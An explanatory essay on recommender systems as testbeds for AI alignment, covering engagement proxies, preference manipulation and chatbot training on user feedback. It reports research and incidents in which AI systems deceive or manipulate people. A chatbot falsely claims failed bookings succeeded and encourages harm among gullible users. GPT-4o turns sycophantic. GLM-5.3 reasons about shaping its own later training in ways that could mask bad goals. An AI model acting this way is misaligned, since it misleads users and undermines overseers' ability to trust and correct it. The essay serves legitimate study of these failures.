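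Pinterest, where people collect images, has taken a different approach. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, say that reinforcement learning remains difficult in production because it needs a lot of data and must choose among a huge number of items. They instead looked for early signs of lasting engagement. Among people who had used the site on at most one day a week for two weeks, they studied which behaviors predicted a rise to at least three days a week over the next two. Saving images and following long chains of related ones, which the company calls a "rabbit hole", were among the best predictors. After adjusting for how much people had seen, moving between many topics predicted a lower chance of such a rise. Pinterest now rewards its ranking models for the deeper kinds of activity on its home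 feed, related images, search and notifications.

The objective is long-term, though the training isn't long-horizon in the strict sense, and Pinterest is looking for a change in the user, from an occasional visitor to a regular one. But people may return because the site has become more useful to them. An earlier Pinterest experiment, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), trained on whether users came back to saved content within a week and raised the number of active users by about 0.1%. We can't tell from such figures whether the recommendations matched users' tastes better or changed them. But they do establish that some large platforms use an objective that counts later engagement, which is the first condition for Russell's mechanism.

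Myopic training wouldn't guarantee safety either. Krueger and colleagues trained programs to maximise only their reward at the present step, in a game where a selfish move gained half a point immediately but lost a full point at the next step. Ordinary training produced programs that made the selfish move, as intended. The researchers then ran many programs in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many programs learned to give up immediate reward for later reward, because those whose earlier moves had left them better off were more likely to be kept and copied. A company that retrains its myopic recommender every week and keeps the versions with the best retention might create similar selection pressure, though nobody has shown that this happens on a real platform.

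Some harmful influences don't need a long horizon. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but reduces trust later. A myopic recommender doesn't account for the lost trust, and reducing clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. Lengthening the horizon can therefore remove one kind of manipulation but create an incentive for another.

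### Which preferences should count

A system can influence people without manipulating them. A program that chooses maths exercises, for example, is useless unless it changes what students believe about maths. In the 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues discuss four features that might distinguish manipulation from other influence: the system has an incentive to influence people, it does so systematically rather than by accident (which they call intent), people are unaware of the influence, and it harms them. Harm is the hardest of these for a designer to deal with, because the designer must decide which preferences to judge it by.

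The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues models this problem mathematically by letting the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, which the system can alter. The usual model scores every outcome with a fixed function. In the paper's main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, and seeing one scores −100. It also turns him into a believer, after which each further one scores +100. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, which is roughly how long-horizon recommenders work, it earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, so its best policy is to convert him.

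Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences prevents this, but if he had arrived as a believer, the system would work to keep him one, even if he began to have doubts. Another character, Derek, longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that judged by his initial preferences would push him into it and keep him there. Judging by final preferences is even worse for Bob, because it rewards the system for turning him into a satisfied believer. Judging by the "natural" preferences of the 2022 paper rules out any improvement on what would have happened anyway, and it doesn't protect Derek either.

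Carroll and his co-authors compare eight such objectives, and each either permits influence that seems wrong or forbids too much. The most cautious one lets the system act only if every version of the person it could bring about would find the result at least as good as doing nothing. For Bob, this leaves doing nothing as the only option. These are toy cases chosen to show that each objective can fail, and they don't show how often it would fail in practice. The researchers also point out that people manage without a theory of this kind when they help friends whose wishes change.

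More practically, the 2023 paper suggests asking users directly, for instance, how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. This would identify many cases in which people regret how a feed has changed them. It would miss Bob's case, since he would refuse the change beforehand and approve of it afterwards. A platform that earns more from Bob after the change has a reason to prefer his second answer.

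## Whether the lessons carry over to more capable AI

The testbed argument also requires more capable systems to fail for the same reasons as recommenders. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon made the fullest case that lessons from recommenders would carry over to the harder problem of aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

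### Shared problems and fast feedback

Vendrov and Nixon argue that recommenders and AGI share several technical problems. Both must withstand unfamiliar or hostile input. Intelligence agencies and companies seeking higher search rankings constantly attack recommenders, with resources that no internal testing team could match. Both must learn from ordinary language what people value, and make good use of careful human judgments, which are expensive to collect. Both should be able to explain their choices and ask users what they want. Designers of both also need to know how people make decisions, and platforms hold the largest records of real decisions.

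Recommenders are attractive testbeds mainly because researchers can discard bad ideas quickly, since an idea tried on a deployed recommender gets a response from a great many people at once. Better recommenders would also be worth money, so early successes should attract funding and talent.

Vendrov and Nixon guess that aligning recommenders would solve 1–10% of the AGI problem, but they don't derive the figure. They multiply it by an estimate from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, that doubling the effort on AI risk would reduce the risk by about 1%. This gives a risk reduction of 0.01–0.1%. The calculation assumes that solving a tenth of the problem would reduce the risk by a tenth as much as doubling the effort would. If it removed a tenth of the risk instead, the result would be a hundred times larger. Vendrov has "very low confidence" that the numbers mean anything, and according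 to the essay, the true share could be 0.1% or 90%.

They first discuss the risk of false confidence. If recommenders became visibly empathetic and reliable, people might hand more decisions to AI in general. If the techniques then stopped working above some level of capability, the danger would have grown despite the technical success. They also concede that a control that reduces anger can be used to increase it, and that a recommender that suppresses anger may suppress justified anger, for instance at a government that failed to plan for a hurricane.

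Progress on at least one of the shared problems has since come from language models, the systems behind chatbots, rather than from recommender research. These models can interpret ordinary language, and recommender researchers have adopted them. Both studies of users' values on X used a language model to rate posts.

### Whether recommenders plan

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, doubted that there was much of a problem to solve. Two of the four sources on harm in Vendrov and Nixon's essay were news articles, and a third was a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm. In a note added in 2021, Vendrov and Nixon accepted this criticism but said their main argument didn't depend on it. Shah replied that people who care mainly about AGI should work on whatever helps most with AGI, which he didn't expect to be recommenders. The evidence that engagement is a poor proxy has improved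 since then, but there is still little evidence of large harms.

Shah's more fundamental objection is that the core difficulty in alignment is a system that acts deliberately and makes plans in situations it has not met before, and that recommenders don't do this. Vendrov called this "the real crux". He replied that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, then a small but growing fraction, can produce complex new sequences of actions in pursuit of an objective, and that they meet new situations all the time. Shah asked how he knew. He thought most systems trained this way are better described as repeating what worked in the past, with possible exceptions only among the largest, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero.

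Large recommenders have since begun to use reinforcement learning. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a deployed video recommender that learns from its users' live responses. This training raised watch time by 0.6% in a test. The developers prefer live responses to a reward model, a network that predicts what users will like, because a recommender can learn to exploit the network's errors. They regard live responses as a direct reflection of what users want, but the findings about replies on X give reason to doubt this. These results do not show that the system plans.

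Vendrov and Shah may both be right. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender showed users posts they disliked to get more clicks later. No designer had chosen that sequence, as Vendrov would predict, but the system learned it by repeating what had led to more clicks, as Shah would predict. A fix that removes the reward for this behavior could work both on such a recommender and on a system that plans. A fix that only blocks a known tactic could fail on the planning system, which might find another.

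Shah also gave an example of how a well-meant change to a recommender could backfire. Suppose a company collects thousands of considered judgments from users and trains a reward model on them. If there are too few examples, the model may give high scores to terrible content unlike anything in its training data, such as posts encouraging suicide. Shah meant this as a reason for caution about recommenders, but alignment researchers fear the same kind of failure on a larger scale in AGI.

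### Alignment and its near-term applications

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training language models on human feedback, drew a related distinction in a 2022 essay, *AI Alignment Is Distinct from Its Near-Term Applications*. He calls an AI aligned with someone if it is trying to do what that person wants. He worried that companies would use alignment techniques to make their products extremely cautious and inoffensive, and that people annoyed by those products would turn against alignment itself. He accepted that work on existing systems can ground alignment research.

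Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, agreed with the distinction but wanted more emphasis on the connection. He found it hard to imagine making today's applications go well without developing tools that would also help later. For recommenders, those tools would be much better ways of inferring what people truly want rather than what they seem to want. He also thought that dismissing near-term work was losing the field allies.

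Christiano responded that some near-term applications might well deserve top priority, but that researchers should be clear about which problem they are solving. He gave the example of a method for detecting when a model produces its answers in an abnormal way. People who judged it as a tool for preventing car crashes would find many of its technical choices strange, and pressure from them could push the research in the wrong direction.

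The car example shows why the choice of application matters. A self-driving car that crashes usually wasn't able to drive safely, whereas the AGI that Christiano worries about could do what people want but does something else. A recommender that promotes ragebait falls between the two because it competently pursues the wrong objective. This makes it a better testbed than the car for studying bad objectives, but it offers little help in detecting a system that hides information it has.

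### Training a chatbot on its users' ratings

Researchers can now look for the same failures directly in language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round, they trained the model to produce more replies like those with high ratings and fewer like those with low ratings. The model had already been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all cases at the start.

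In the therapy setting, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good ratings to replies that supported them, so the chatbot learned to encourage them. In the booking setting, a ticket-buying tool failed without the user seeing it, and users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to raise doubts about the trip. In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. Those who tried it enjoyed it at first and rated later replies more highly, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. In conversations about politics, it learned to agree strongly with whatever the user believed.

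These behaviors emerged within a few rounds. The advice setting comes closest to Russell's mechanism, because the chatbot gains by changing what the user does. The researchers call this setting unrealistic, though. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Longer conversations, of up to ten exchanges, made training unstable and didn't significantly increase the harm.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", by giving them background descriptions that suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when these were just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This behavior is easy to miss, because someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no gameable users. The chatbot also scored no differently from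 the original on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity.

Neither remedy tested was reliable. Mixing in safety data barely reduced harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data, but it improved scores on the standard tests. This is the kind of false confidence Vendrov and Nixon feared, though within a single product. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of them.

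Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender also manipulated only some of its users. Someone who knew this could have predicted that a chatbot might treat susceptible users differently, so at least the hypothesis carried over. But in both studies the researchers created the users who could be exploited. Williams and colleagues argue that their result requires only that a few such people exist. They also cite a separate study with real annotators, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people judging them.

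### The GPT-4o update

Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

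The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that these users were also more likely to return to this version daily. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. The company completed the release on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI replaced it with a version that Sam Altman, its chief executive, had described as too sycophantic.

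The proxy failed much as it does in a feed. Ratings measured how a reply felt at the time, and OpenAI gave them too much weight. Nothing in its account suggests that the model gained by changing its users, or that it planned anything. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but no one can tell from such cases how many of the crises the ratings caused.

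In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. YouTube had made a similar change to reduce clickbait, and both changes risk rewarding a system for changing its users. How OpenAI measures satisfaction therefore matters. *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company doesn't aim to hold people's attention, but also that it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a company memo in October 2025 set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

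When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported protests from users who found its successor cold. About 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used GPT-4o every day. Like Bob after his conversion, the protesters approved of what they had, but their approval doesn't establish that the model was good for them.

### Hearts, thumbs and longer conversations

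Meta has published a controlled test of a similar reward. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which replies from Meta's chatbot would receive a heart. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, but those who gave them more often on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. The researchers added the model's prediction to the chatbot's training reward, in which helpfulness had a fixed weight of 0.7 and safety a fixed weight of 0.3. In a live test, hearts rose by 9.7% when the prediction had a weight of 0.1 and by 28% when it had a weight of 0.3.

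The reward is a weighted sum, like a feed's ranking score, and it produced a similar problem. Measured helpfulness fell as the weight on hearts increased, and at both weights safety was lower than it was without hearts. When the researchers put too much emphasis on hearts, the chatbot began ending its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

Two studies from 2026 suggest that ratings and retention can favour worse behaviour than this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, looking for ones that might distort users' beliefs, make value judgments for them or take over personal decisions. Fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting beliefs. But among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these kinds got more thumbs-up than average. A model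 trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness also sometimes scored the riskier reply higher. The study measures potential harm. Some people may want to defer to a chatbot, though others said they regretted sending messages it had written for them.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations in which people had developed delusions. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the person or the chatbot, as after other messages. They continued for over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These messages may not be the cause, because people who are already attached to the chatbot may be more likely both to send or receive them and to talk for longer. A reward model trained to predict conversation length would give the messages high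 scores even if they didn't make conversations longer.

A randomized trial gives firmer evidence that chatbots can change what people want. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers adjusted the internal activity of language models to vary how strongly they sought a relationship with the user, and studied the effects on 3,534 people. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less and less, but became more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The trial found no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. As in the field experiments on feeds, the researchers chose the direction of the influence, so the trial doesn't show that a system would learn to influence people this way on its own.

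### Failures without a counterpart

Other failures depend on a system that can reason about its own situation. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes such reasoning, found during a review of routine tests for Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. The language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape later models, although nothing in the tests mentioned training. For example, it considered that a misaligned action now might make similar actions more likely later. It seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep its goals, and act on them after release.

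Højmark and Newman suspect that this habit grew out of models' broader habit of reasoning about what a test rewards. OpenAI found that some of its own models reasoned about this so elaborately that its researchers had trouble telling whether a model thought it was being tested.

| Failure | Recommenders | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizing a poor proxy | Deployed systems, such as X's weight on replies | Deployed systems: GPT-4o's ratings and Meta's hearts |
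| Gaining by influencing users | Simulations | Simulated users in Williams and colleagues |
| Treating susceptible users differently | Simulations | Simulated users in Williams and colleagues |
| Making false statements about its own actions | No clear counterpart | The booking setting in Williams and colleagues |
| Reasoning about tests or later training | No clear counterpart | GLM-5.3 and some OpenAI models |

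The last row needs a qualification, because recommenders also shape their own later training. Krueger and colleagues' programs even learned to give up immediate reward. But they learned this through selection, and a developer could have prevented it by not copying the most successful programs. GLM-5.3 can work out in a single conversation, from general knowledge, that training may follow, and changing how developers select among models wouldn't remove that knowledge.

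Researchers are studying such failures directly in language models, without recommender systems. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common.

### What recommenders still offer

Shah's advice to work on alignment directly has therefore become easier to follow. When he gave it, he could name only three systems that might do more than repeat past successes. Researchers can now examine widely available models that reason about their own training.

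Recommenders no longer stand out for their scale. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in 2025, and Meta tested each version of its chatbot on at least a million prompts. Chatbot companies also face commercial pressure, and OpenAI has set a target for daily users. Recommenders have a longer record of effects on people. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge ran for six months, while the trial of relationship-seeking models ran for four weeks. This difference will shrink as researchers run longer trials with chatbots.

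Recommenders keep some practical advantages as testbeds. A browser extension can reorder a commercial feed without the company's help and leave every post unchanged, so researchers can isolate the effect of the ranking. A chatbot writes its own replies, and outsiders can't adjust the internal activity of a commercial model kept on a company's servers. A recommender also chooses from a known list of items, which makes it easier to calculate what a user would have seen under a different policy.

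Feeds also connect people. A change in ranking affects what politicians and publishers post, who gets an audience, and how supporters of one party see the other. Most chatbot conversations involve one person, so studying them reveals less about how a system should weigh the interests of many people who disagree.
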